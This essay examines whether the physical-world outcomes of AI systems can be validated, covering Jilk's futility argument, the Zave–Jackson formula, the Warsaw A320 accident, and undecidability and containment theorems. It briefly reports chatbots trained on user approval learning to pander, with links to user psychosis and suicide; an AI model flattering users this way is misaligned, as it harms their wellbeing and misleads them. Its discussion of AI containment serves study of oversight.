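# Can the physical-world outcomes of AI systems be validated?

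## What does it mean to validate what an AI system does to the world?

In engineering, validation means checking that a system in use achieves what people wanted from it, while verification means checking only that it meets a stated specification. For a program that sorts a list, the two are almost the same. They differ more when software drives a car or sends messages on someone's behalf, as AI systems now do, because people then want a certain state of the world, such as a passenger arriving unhurt, and the specification covers only the software's inputs and outputs. Researchers disagree over how far anyone can validate the results. Jilk (2016) argued in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that attempts to validate outcomes in the physical world are futile. The opposing view is that validation works within limits that engineers can state.

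The split between the two jobs is old. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, credits the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with picturing a specification as a firewall between the question of whether a program satisfies its specification and the question of whether anyone would like to have a program that does. The first is about building the program right, and the second is about building the right program. Mathematics works well for the first question because engineers designed computers so that formal reasoning about them would be reliable, which isn't true of physical systems such as the weather.

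AI safety researchers have adopted this division of labour with small changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It uses "specification" for defining how people want the system to behave, and "validation" for checking that this specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Once the system is built, verification assesses whether it meets the specification. Engineers also use "validation" more widely, to include checking the finished system in use, and the dispute over outcomes is about this wider sense. The two senses are closer than they look, because whether a specification meets people's needs depends on the results of following it. Bengio and colleagues call validation against downstream effects on society "fundamentally challenging".

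### Intention, action and outcome

For example, a pavement delivery robot may have the intention of bringing a parcel to number 12 without touching anyone, in the thin sense that its planning software represents this goal. The system's actions are its outputs: commands to the wheel motors and a text message telling the customer that the robot is outside. Outcomes are what then happens in the world. The parcel arrives, but a cyclist swerves round the robot and clips a parked car, and the customer misses a step while reading the message on the stairs.

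The location of the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Jilk puts it where digital output passes to the motors, the furthest point that computation reaches, because anyone assessing what happens beyond it has to predict physics as well as read code. He associates verification with rules about actions, and validation with the consequences of those actions. The robot could have a faultless plan and still send the wrong commands, or send exactly the commands its makers specified and still hurt someone. Further argument is therefore needed to get from evidence about the plan to a conclusion about the commands, and from evidence about the commands to a conclusion about injuries.

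### From specification to requirement

Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist, worked out what that last argument has to contain. By Zave's account the work began with ideas Jackson had turned over for many years, and it matured in a joint paper of 1997. It fits on one line:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about the world that people want to be true. S is the specification, a statement of how the machine must behave at its boundary, given its inputs. W stands for the facts about the world that hold regardless of what the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches the scheme to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

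*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The requirement is that the car rise to a floor and stop there. The software can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor, so a specification that meets the requirement has to rely on facts about the equipment. With the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it. After the motor is switched off, a rising car travels another 8 inches. Given these facts, the specification can be to switch the motor on, wait for the sensor to come on, and switch the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, and it coasts 8 inches and stops 0.25 inch below it.

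The symbol ⊢ means that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the world, so every fact the argument relies on must be in W, where someone can check it. If a worn part lengthens the coast to ten inches, W is false. The software still cuts the motor at the right instant and the machine still meets S, but passengers face a step of an inch and three-quarters, even though the reasoning from W and S to R was sound.

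A false W can look reasonable. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when engine speed rises, on the assumption that engine speed rises if and only if the driver wants to set off. But air conditioning also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release when nobody intends to drive. A team that studied only brakes and drivers would have had no reason to consider the air conditioning.

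Some requirements cannot be met by any S. Suppose the lift's owner wants a request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. Jackson points out that no software can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because nothing at the machine's boundary distinguishes one passenger from another. The only remedy is to change the world by adding equipment that can distinguish them.

### The landing at Warsaw

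On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw with 70 people aboard. One pilot and one passenger died. The aircraft had three braking devices: spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels down; reverse thrust from the engines; and wheel brakes. The official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the exact conditions under which each would work. Using spoilers or reverse thrust at the wrong moment in flight could cause a crash, so the designers made both depend on signs that the aircraft had landed.

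| Device | Condition for it to work | In action, after first contact with the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg of load on each main landing-gear leg, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots | 11 seconds (fully out) |
| Reverse thrust | The same load on both main legs; wheel speed does not count | 14 seconds (full power) |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed | about 13 seconds |

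Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots fast to allow for it. They also had a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit. They banked against the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway covered in water. Four seconds later they had the reverse levers at full, but the levers had no effect and the pilots could not override the lock. The left landing gear registered contact nine seconds after the right, when the aircraft had 1,275 metres of runway left. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

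For reverse thrust, the scheme comes out like this:

- R: the pilots can use reverse thrust whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight.
- S: allow reverse thrust exactly when the sensors show load on both main legs.
- W: the sensors show load on both main legs exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from W and S. W is true on an ordinary landing, but at Warsaw the extra airspeed kept the wings generating lift, so the landing gear carried little weight and the tyres aquaplaned. According to another page from the University of Bielefeld, they slid on the water without spinning up to the speed the brakes needed. The braking logic behaved as its designers had specified, so checking the software against S, however thoroughly, would have found no fault.

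Michael Jackson made the example famous among software engineers, but the usual version simplifies the aircraft's logic. In van Lamsweerde's version, the false assumption is that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. On the actual aircraft, reverse thrust depended on load alone, and either load or wheel rotation would have been enough to deploy the spoilers. The form of the mistake is the same. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, above all continuing a landing that they could still have abandoned, and not to the logic. They said that the aircraft's design and a manual that lacked detail had also affected what the crew did. Warsaw is therefore good evidence that a system can meet S while R fails, but much weaker evidence about how much that failure contributed to two deaths.

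The words in W were part of the trouble. Most passengers would have said the aircraft was on the runway during the roughly six seconds when the right main leg and the nose wheel had registered contact but the left main leg had not. Jackson holds that every basic term needs a written rule for recognising the thing it names, that such rules always leave hard cases, and that a claim to have met a requirement can be no more accurate than those rules. His own example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve.

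Daniel Jackson (2008), a computer scientist at MIT, cites a count in which code caused only 3% of software-related deaths, and finds that most of the problems lie in the interaction between people and computers. If that is even roughly right, verifying code addresses only a small part of the harm.

### Open-ended consequences

Warsaw was a difficult problem but a contained one. Everyone could have named the harm in advance, and the accident was over 34 seconds after the first wheel touched down. A robot arm in a fenced factory cell is even more contained. It may hit someone who has climbed in, or drop what it is carrying. W stays short and true mainly because of the fence and a gate that cuts the power, and the arm's effects end when it stops.

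An AI agent with an email account and a payment card might be asked to rent out a flat. Its actions are messages and payments, but their outcomes depend on what the readers of those messages do. A tenant might give up a job to move, a neighbour might raise the rent next door, and a rival landlord's own agent might respond within the minute. These consequences are open-ended, meaning that no fixed list covers the kinds of effect they include or the places, people and dates they reach.

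Other systems lack such a list too. Jackson writes that even a lift's equipment can fail in an unlimited number of ways, such as a loss of power, a broken switch contact, motor or cable, or a stuck sensor. But these failures lead to only a handful of harms, nearly all of them to people in or near the shaft, and a separate safety system can detect faults and act on them. With the letting agent, there is no list even of the harms. Deciding which parts of the world are relevant is hard even for a handbrake, as van Lamsweerde found when he asked whether its designers should allow for a car thief who releases it. He thought the decision was harder still for systems whose outside components come and go beyond the machine's control.

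There is also no natural date at which to stop counting effects. Bengio and colleagues describe how training a chatbot to say what users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions, and they link such behaviour to psychosis and suicide among users. Every message may look harmless when the system sends it, because the harm lies in what the user comes to believe and do afterwards.

People and other machines also react to the system. Jackson insists that W must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, since installing a system nearly always changes its surroundings. W is therefore a forecast, and he singles out traffic patterns and human habits and skills as notoriously hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which do not behave quite as people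 do.

None of this depends on how capable the software is. The same model would need a far longer W to write to strangers outside the fence than to sort parts inside it.

### Certainty, a bound, or better than the alternative

"Validated" can refer to claims of very different strength. Suppose the delivery robot's makers want to show that it does not injure pedestrians. They might claim that it never will, that it injures someone on fewer than one delivery in a million, or that it injures fewer people than bicycle couriers doing the same rounds.

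We could be certain of R only if W had no exceptions, and Jackson thinks that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of them. A proof of R from W and S is still worth having, but it guarantees R only where W holds, and proof alone cannot show that a model matches the world.

A bound on frequency asks for less. If R follows whenever W and S both hold, then R can fail only when one of them does, so

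P(R fails) ≤ P(W fails) + P(S fails)

where P is the probability on a given delivery. Say the assumptions about pavements and people break down once in 10,000 deliveries, and the software departs from its specification once in a million. Injuries then occur on at most 101 deliveries in a million, and 100 of those come from W. Perfecting the software would lower the bound by one. Most of the labour in a claim of this kind therefore goes into finding out how often the world departs from the assumptions, and van Lamsweerde noted that engineers had little support for requirements expressed as percentages. Bengio and colleagues hope for quantitative bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but report that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

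Robots can be compared with couriers without a complete W, as long as both face the same streets and weather and someone counts the same injuries for both. Of the three, this comparison is also the easiest for a poor system to pass, since the couriers may be worse. It doesn't measure the risk of disasters too rare to appear in either record.

One landing like Warsaw is enough to refute a claim of certainty, but not a claim of a low failure rate, since the aircraft had already made 6,721 flights. One accident also can't establish whether the locks on the spoilers and reverse thrust prevented more accidents than they contributed to. Jilk wrote about certainty and put comparative standards outside his scope. He allowed that some methods might give "some confidence" that one approach to general AI is safer than another, though he expected limits there too.

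## Why did David Jilk argue that validating physical outcomes is futile?

Jilk's paper began as a complaint that writers on the dangers of general AI, which can work in any environment rather than at just one task, were using what he calls "language of certainty". His examples are "guarantee" and "ensure" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, "ensure" and "prove" in a research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, and "exact application of an exact art" in a chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jilk wanted such language out of the discussion altogether. The Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, helped pay for the work. The paper came out again as a book chapter in 2018.

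The people he criticised were more careful than those phrases suggest. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) ask for AI that is robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", but they define verification as methods that yield "high confidence". They also make every verification theorem conditional, so that behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. They write that a verified system can still do harm because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may allow things that people find highly undesirable. Yudkowsky (2006) opens a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

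So neither thought that safety would be easy. Jilk objected to certainty even as a goal, because he thought that holding systems to a standard of perfect safety draws effort away from what people can control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still uses the language of certainty, defining validation as "ensuring" that a system meets people's needs.

### Histories, rules and a theorem

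Jilk assumes throughout that people agree on which outcomes are desirable, though he considers that an extremely hard problem too. He adapts a model from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to describe an agent's behaviour without specifying how the agent works inside. The agent runs in cycles, each time outputting an action from a set Y and then receiving a percept, or input, from a set X.

Suppose the delivery robot at a kerb has two actions, *go* and *wait*, and two percepts, *clear* and *person*. A history is the full record of what it has done and sensed, such as "wait, person, wait, clear, go, clear". H, the set of all possible histories, contains four histories of one cycle, 16 of two cycles and 1,048,576 of ten.

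G is the set of Good histories, which comply with some rule. The rule here could be that the robot may go only if its latest percept was *clear*, so its first action has to be *wait*. The history above is then in G, but "wait, person, go, clear" is not, even if nobody got hurt. Of the million or so ten-cycle histories, 39,366 are in G. Jilk calls a set like this a deontology, after the ethical theories that judge an act by rules and not by its results. Histories can be of any length, so G is infinite, and whoever specifies it has to use a rule instead of a list.

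Jilk requires G to be non-trivial, meaning that some histories are Good and some are Bad. G must also be viable, meaning that an agent that has followed the rule so far can always continue to follow it. The kerb rule is viable because waiting is always allowed.

The agent's policy, P, takes the history so far and returns the next action. A policy has the property that Jilk calls V if it never turns a Good history into a Bad one:

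for every history (x, y) in G and every percept x′, the history (xx′, yP(x, y)) is also in G

Here x and y are the strings of percepts and actions so far, and P(x, y) is the policy's next action. Jilk uses "verifying an agent" to mean establishing that its policy has property V. The policy "go if the last percept was *clear*, otherwise wait" obviously has this property.

Jilk's theorem is that no general procedure can answer this question correctly for every policy. He describes one policy that has V and one that lacks it, then applies Henry Rice's 1953 result that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, the kerb robot's program might follow the rule while checking each cycle whether another whole number is a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, and go regardless of its percepts once it finds one. Someone would have to settle the conjecture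 to certify that program.

Jilk describes the result as "unsurprising". Yudkowsky had already cited Rice in 2006, and answered that engineers can build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately use designs they understand. Both whether the theorem holds and how much it rules out when engineers can choose their designs are questions about actions. The formalism contains only strings of symbols, with no road, cyclist or injury, and Jilk says he left out the environment's behaviour on purpose. Even a perfect procedure for deciding V would show only that the robot never goes once it has sensed a person.

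### Working backwards from outcomes

The rule at the kerb is meant to keep people from being hurt, so the designers have to choose G so that an agent that follows it produces Good outcomes. Jilk describes two ways of doing this, both of which require a world model. The designers can start from acceptable outcomes and work out which actions lead to them, or start from unacceptable outcomes and forbid the actions that would cause them.

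The kerb rule shows how quickly the model has to grow. A cyclist may come round the corner just after the robot has sensed *clear*, or the sensor may miss a child in a dark coat. While the robot waits, it may block the dropped kerb, forcing a wheelchair user into the road. The designers could add a rule for each case, but the robot would need new percepts to follow it, and the rule would depend on facts about bicycles, coats and wheelchairs. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, G is the specification S, and the requirement R is that nobody gets hurt. Jilk claims that for a general agent nobody can write the W that would connect S to R.

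Jilk argues that physics and chemistry are incomplete, and that even where the laws are known, chaotic effects and problems such as the motion of three bodies under gravity allow only limited prediction. He also asks which combinations of motor movements, given which light patterns and vibrations, would constitute the Good. Because an intelligent agent will also deal with people, a model of the outcomes would have to include psychology and sociology, which he considers far less successful than physics. As an example, he says AI developers will presumably use microprocessors, but nothing in the validation of those chips ensured that people would use them to develop only Good AI.

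The designers might try to make W smaller by restricting the agent. Jilk thinks this probably begs the question, because an agent with few abilities is much less likely to be generally intelligent. He also argues that since nobody can know all the consequences of an action, there is no "bright line" between restrictions that guarantee Good outcomes and restrictions that don't. For example, a robot with no arms can't drop a parcel on anyone, but it can still send a message that distracts a customer on the stairs.

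Jilk concludes that absolute guarantees of only Good outcomes are "completely ruled out", and that even some confidence requires strong restrictions on what the agent can do and where. He puts it more strongly in his abstract, writing that if the concern is with outcomes in the physical world, "attempts at validation are futile". That is true if validation requires certainty. If validation can also mean gathering evidence that harm is rare, his argument does not show that it is futile, and his own remark about confidence allows for some such evidence.

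Jilk also writes in the abstract that the paper "demonstrates" this conclusion, but he bases it on observations about the state of physics and the human sciences, not on a theorem. His formalism does not define "outcome" or "world model", and his proof that V is undecidable does not mention them. The conclusion about outcomes and the undecidability result are therefore independent. A mistake in the proof would not weaken the argument from missing world models, and a perfect science of human behaviour would not make V decidable.

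Writers who cite the work can easily lose this difference. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the limits of AI safety, discusses Jilk in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) under the single heading of "unverifiability", along with mathematical proofs and software. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) continues the formal side, with theorems about whether a given program has a given alignment property.

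One unforeseen exception to W is enough for the argument from world models to rule out certainty. But the argument rules out certainty about Jackson's lift in the same way, so it doesn't yet show that AI is a special case.

Jilk's stronger premise is that validation would require "successful and complete" models of the world. Yudkowsky's draft contains a counterexample, though he wrote it before Jilk's paper and for another purpose. A civil engineer can state that a bridge will support vehicles of up to 30 tons without knowing the exact load at which it would collapse. She chooses a design she can analyse and leaves a safety margin. Her model can be badly incomplete as long as its errors make the bridge seem weaker than it is.

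Jilk could answer that a bridge engineer knows in advance which outcome to worry about and can limit the weight of traffic, whereas a general agent has no set list of harms and no limit on the situations it meets. This seems a better defence than arguing that physics is incomplete, which is true for bridges too. His case would then depend on how open-ended the agent's consequences are.

### An agent with provably good intentions

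Jilk's other argument is about what a proof covers when it applies to only part of a system. He uses "outer agent" for the whole computational system, up to its boundary with the motors, and "homunculi" for any smaller agents inside it.

Jilk imagines a robot with an inner module that has just two possible outputs. One means that the module will choose a Good action, and the other a Bad one. Conscientious developers write the module so that it always outputs the first, and they can easily prove that it does. But the code that drives the wheels is outside the module, so the developers have "an agent with provably good intentions" and have learned nothing about whether the robot will run someone over.

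Nobody would offer such a proof, but Jilk thinks respected designs have a milder form of the same fault. His main example is *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), which describes systems in three layers. The top layer is a small decision-making program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The middle layer is control software, such as an autopilot, which may include neural networks, and the bottom layer is the hardware. A tool called a model checker runs the top program through every possible execution, with every combination of perceptions it might receive, and checks whether each run meets a requirement written in logic.

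One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. As they point out, the robot could be wrong, since its sensors might miss a person under the rubble. For an unmanned aircraft, they used a provision from Britain's Rules of the Air that two aircraft in danger of a head-on collision must each "alter its course to the right". They verified that if the decision-making program believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. This statement is about the program's beliefs, not the aircraft's actual course, which is what the provision covers. If the lower layers report the heading wrongly, the aircraft can turn left into the other one while the statement remains true.

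Jilk explains the gap between a logical intention and an action by listing what has to go right. The agent's symbols must refer to the right things in the world, its model must be accurate, its plan must suit the model, and it must not change its intention halfway. His example is the order "never kill a human", where the difficulty starts with the word "kill". Layered designs are easier to verify because their proofs leave out most of these requirements. He sees a fairly direct trade-off, in which a model of intention becomes more complex the more closely it is tied to real actions.

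Some of this criticism is unfair. Fisher and colleagues state that their guarantees are about a system's decisions, "not about its overall effects", and they give the same reason as Jilk, that nobody can have a precise model of the real world. They leave the control software to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to tests in real environments. They also distinguish whether a system chooses correctly given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate, and claim to have dealt only with the first. Jilk acknowledges in a footnote that they discuss the difficulty of consequences at length, but faults them for not separating intentions from actions as clearly. He is right about this. An "action" in their notation may be a symbol such as *go_to_path* that the decision-making program hands to another part of the software, which puts it on the intention side of Jilk's boundary.

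Jilk goes too far, however, when he writes in his abstract that such architectures fail to provide "any guarantees", because a guarantee about decisions has some value. Fisher and colleagues failed to verify that a satellite's program would always return it to its path, but the attempt led them to several bugs, including one that made the satellite try to move to two places at once. They also want to distinguish a system that causes harm by mistake from one that chose an option it believed was dangerous. People who certify aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, but they can examine software's choices in detail.

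Size is a more serious problem for layered designs. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Fisher said that formal verification takes a lot of resources, that the aim is to keep the decision-making part as small as possible, and that verifying very large agents is likely to be infeasible. In his team's approach, the planning software sits in the lower modules, and the verified part chooses among the plans they produce. If designers make a system more capable by enlarging those modules, more of what determines its behaviour is outside the proof. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), whose authors include Dennis and Fisher, claims only that formal verification of core parts "can provide some evidence", and treats validation in the target environment as a separate task.

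Jilk makes the same criticism of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for armed robots, which checks each proposed use of force against rules from the laws of war. One rule forbids attacking a target the software has identified if it is close to a cultural landmark. The rule is easy to apply once the perception software has correctly labelled the landmark, but Jilk objects that the design takes this labelling for granted. He quotes Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) on the importance of such labels, for instance whether a building is a church or a hospital. Brundage concludes that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more probable in some situations but can't guarantee it.

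Arkin, who wrote about the design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, did not promise certainty either. He told *The New York Times* in 2008 that his hypothesis was that robots could behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can. Soldiers also misidentify buildings. Jilk shows where Arkin's robots could go wrong, but not that they would go wrong more often than soldiers do.

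### What Jilk allows

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all policies, but Jilk accepts that people may still prove things about a particular agent. For example, an agent that never outputs anything breaks no rule. He expects proofs about useful agents to be very laborious, because developers would have to repeat them whenever they changed the code, and a proof about a system that learns would have to cover every possible history of percepts. Chip makers manage something similar, but they start with a stable specification because people have built chips before. General intelligence was an unsolved problem when Jilk wrote, so he expected its specification to keep changing.

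He also accepts that a separate filter could check each action just before it reaches the motors, and that its makers could probably verify it. But the filter would enforce G, so a badly chosen G would still allow bad outcomes. If the agent can design its own successor, writing G also becomes a problem, because the rules would have to allow only successors that follow the rules, which again raises an undecidable question about programs. Requiring every successor to carry the same filter might avoid this, but would limit the kinds of successor the agent could build.

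Jilk's largest concession is that limited and abstract methods can be useful for systems "operating in a narrow and regulated domain". He directs his conclusions at general AI, but many systems fall between the two. The software that rents out flats is not generally intelligent in Jilk's sense, since it does not have to operate in every environment, but its domain is hardly narrow, since it sends messages to strangers. Jilk gives no test for deciding when a domain is narrow enough for validation to work.

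Jilk thinks developers of general AI can improve the probabilities, but that "to a significant extent we will simply have to take our chances". He does not estimate those chances or discuss how to measure them.

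## Does the undecidability theorem hold, and what does it rule out?

Jilk's theorem is false as stated, because its conditions allow rules that no agent could follow. A small change to the conditions makes it true, but the corrected theorem still rules out less than people who cite such results often think.

### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine whether each program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it returns an even number for every input. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines, which anyone can check.

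Suppose a checker can read any robot's program and always correctly determine whether the robot follows the kerb rule, which lets a robot go only if its latest percept was *clear*. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to defeat such a checker. A programmer puts a copy of it inside a new robot, which runs the copy on the robot's own code. If the copy outputs that the robot follows the rule, the robot goes in front of the next person it senses. If the copy outputs that the robot breaks the rule, the robot waits at the kerb for ever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

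The same reasoning applies to properties other than danger and to programs other than AI. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, yet programmers do prove that particular sorting programs are correct. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to intelligence and concludes that no algorithm can correctly certify in every case whether an agent is generally intelligent.

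### The flaw in Jilk's proof

To apply Rice's theorem, Jilk needs at least one policy that has property V, meaning that it never turns a Good history into a Bad one. He takes this policy from his assumption that the rule is viable, which he writes like this:

for every history (x, y) in G and every percept x′, there is an action y′ such that (xx′, yy′) is in G

In Jilk's model the agent acts before it receives the percept, but this condition lets the Good action depend on that percept. Suppose the rule is that *go* is Good if the next percept is *clear*, and *wait* is Good if it is *person*. Every percept then has a Good action, so the rule is viable by Jilk's definition. But no policy can follow it, because whichever action the robot chooses, the next percept may be the one that makes the other action Good. No policy therefore has V, and a program that prints "no" for every policy correctly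 answers the question that Jilk calls uncomputable.

Researchers who derive control programs automatically from specifications know this problem well. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) calls a specification realizable if the system has a strategy that meets it whatever inputs arrive. Its example of an unrealizable specification is one that the system can still meet for some inputs. Jilk's proof requires the realizable kind:

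for every history (x, y) in G, there is an action y′ such that, for every percept x′, (xx′, yy′) is in G

Elsewhere in the paper, Jilk defines a rule as "consequence-independent" if the final percept makes no difference to whether a history is Good. Under such a rule, an action that is Good with one next percept is Good with all of them, so the stronger condition follows from viability. The original kerb rule is consequence-independent. Jilk could have obtained the stronger condition by assuming consequence-independence, but his theorem does not assume it.

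Another gap is that Rice's theorem is about programs, so it applies only if some program can compute a policy that has V. For example, all possible programs could be numbered, and a rule could require the robot in cycle *n* to go if program *n* eventually halts and to wait if it runs for ever. In every cycle one action is Good, whatever the next percept. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so no program can follow this rule, and "no" is again always the right answer.

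It is enough that G is decidable, meaning some program can always tell whether a history is in G, and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. A program can then find a Good action by trying each action in turn. A policy that always outputs the last action of a shortest Bad history lacks V.

The repaired theorem applies when G meets these requirements, contains the empty history but not every history, and always allows an action that stays Good whatever comes next. Under these conditions, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it has V. Most rules an engineer would write for a machine meet these conditions, so the mistake only slightly weakens Jilk's conclusion about verification.

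### Checking one program

No single procedure works for every program, but people can still check particular ones, as Jilk accepts. The kerb policy, "go if the last percept was *clear*, otherwise wait", has V for histories of any length, which is easy to prove from the code. Whatever axioms people use, there will be some programs that follow the rule but that they can't prove do so. Developers don't have to deploy those programs.

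A checker can also be allowed to reply "don't know". It can then be right whenever it gives a definite answer, but it will reject some harmless programs. That may be acceptable to a company deciding which delivery robots to put on the pavement.

Refuting a policy is easier than confirming it. Suppose that G is decidable and the policy always produces an action. A tester can run the policy on every possible sequence of one percept, then every sequence of two, and so on, checking each resulting history against G. If the policy can ever break the rule in use, this search will find a violation after finitely many steps. Otherwise, the search runs forever without reaching a point where the tester can declare the policy safe.

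Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He was thinking of testers who have time for only a small sample of cases, whereas the search above fails to confirm compliance even with unlimited time. He advised developing a program and its proof together.

With a fixed horizon, the search ends, but it can take too long to be practical. The policy determines the robot's actions, so only the percepts have to be enumerated. If the kerb robot runs for 20 cycles, its two possible percepts can form 1,048,576 sequences, which a computer making a billion checks a second could search in about a millisecond. With ten possible percepts there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same computer would take about 3,200 years. Adding one cycle raises that to about 32,000 years. A camera can deliver far more than ten different images, so the search for a robot with a camera would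 take far longer.

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, make a similar calculation for the paths through a program. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has about 10³⁰ paths, and many scientific simulators are a hundred times as long. This is a strong argument against trying every case but a much weaker one against proof, which can cover all the cases at once by using the program's structure, as the proof about the kerb policy does. Symons and Horner accept that model checking has produced impressive results.

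They can support the claim that no single method will work for all programs that do arithmetic and all specifications, but they go too far in arguing that no such program can be completely verified. It is easy, for instance, to prove that a program that doubles whole numbers satisfies the specification "the output is even".

### Other impossibility theorems

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues first released in 2016. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and otherwise lets it act. They then describe a program, HaltHarm, that runs any chosen program on any chosen input and, if that program halts, executes an instruction called HarmHumans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the chosen program halts, so a perfect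 detector of harm would solve Turing's halting problem.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a container that blocks every harmful program and no harmless one. A more cautious container could refuse to run HaltHarm until someone had proved that the program inside it never halts. It would block some harmless programs but still prevent harm. The proof also represents harm as a labelled instruction. Alfonseca and colleagues chose this to show that containment fails even in the best case, but as a result their theorem has no bearing on which motor commands or emails would injure people.

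They anticipate the reply that verification works for restricted classes of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think this can't help with a superintelligence, which would be written in a language able to express any computation and take the state of the world as its input. But a powerful language doesn't make every program in it hard to check, and the kerb policy is just as easy to prove correct in Python. A system that can run any program may also have few ways to act on the results, like an office computer with no connection to the safe. The point about the state of the world is better, but it concerns how much a proof would have to assume about the world, which has little to do with computability.

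One of their examples has since been resolved. In 2016, about 40 Turing machines (very simple idealised computers) with only five states seemed never to halt, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines halt, with a proof that a computer checked. This was possible even though no algorithm can do the same for machines of every size.

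Other theorems concern how much computation a problem requires. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, considers an AI system that has to interpret ambiguous rules. Each of *n* terms has two possible meanings, constraints forbid some combinations, and the system must determine whether any consistent reading exists. Young proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed reading is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method that finds a consistent reading in every case where one exists.

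In Young's example, "helpful" can mean doing what users request or serving their best interests, "honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" can mean not sharing conversations or not recording them. Young adds the constraints that doing what users request rules out defining privacy as not recording conversations, and that correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

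The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't support Young's inference that a system that replies quickly to a complex question of this kind cannot be completely verifying its interpretation of a particular set of rules. Anyone can check eight combinations by hand, for instance. A more serious limitation is that consistency is a weak test of understanding. Five readings in the example are consistent, but the people who wrote the rules may have meant only one of them.

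*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects newer results about neural networks. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, and verification is in a much harder complexity class for one simplified version of the transformer, the design behind chatbots. Großmann concludes that alignment is not solvable in general, but notes that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

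Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 impossibility results and sort them by mechanism. They put Rice's theorem under deduction, the category for limits on certainty. Other categories cover intractable problems, trade-offs between goals that nobody can maximise together, and two ways in which limited data can leave the truth unsettled. Brcic and Yampolskiy label Rice's theorem and "unverifiability" as results about formal mathematical models, not about systems that learn about the world from observations. They acknowledge that some of the claims on their list have no proof, and they find that certain theorems are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions.

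They conclude that deductive impossibilities "deny 100%-guarantees for security". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, concludes something similar about complete control of a superintelligence, and recommends managing risk and accepting a small error rate. These theorems don't establish how small that rate could be. A program built to defeat a checker proves that the checker fails at least once, but it isn't evidence of how often ordinary programs cause harm.

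### Designing systems that people can check

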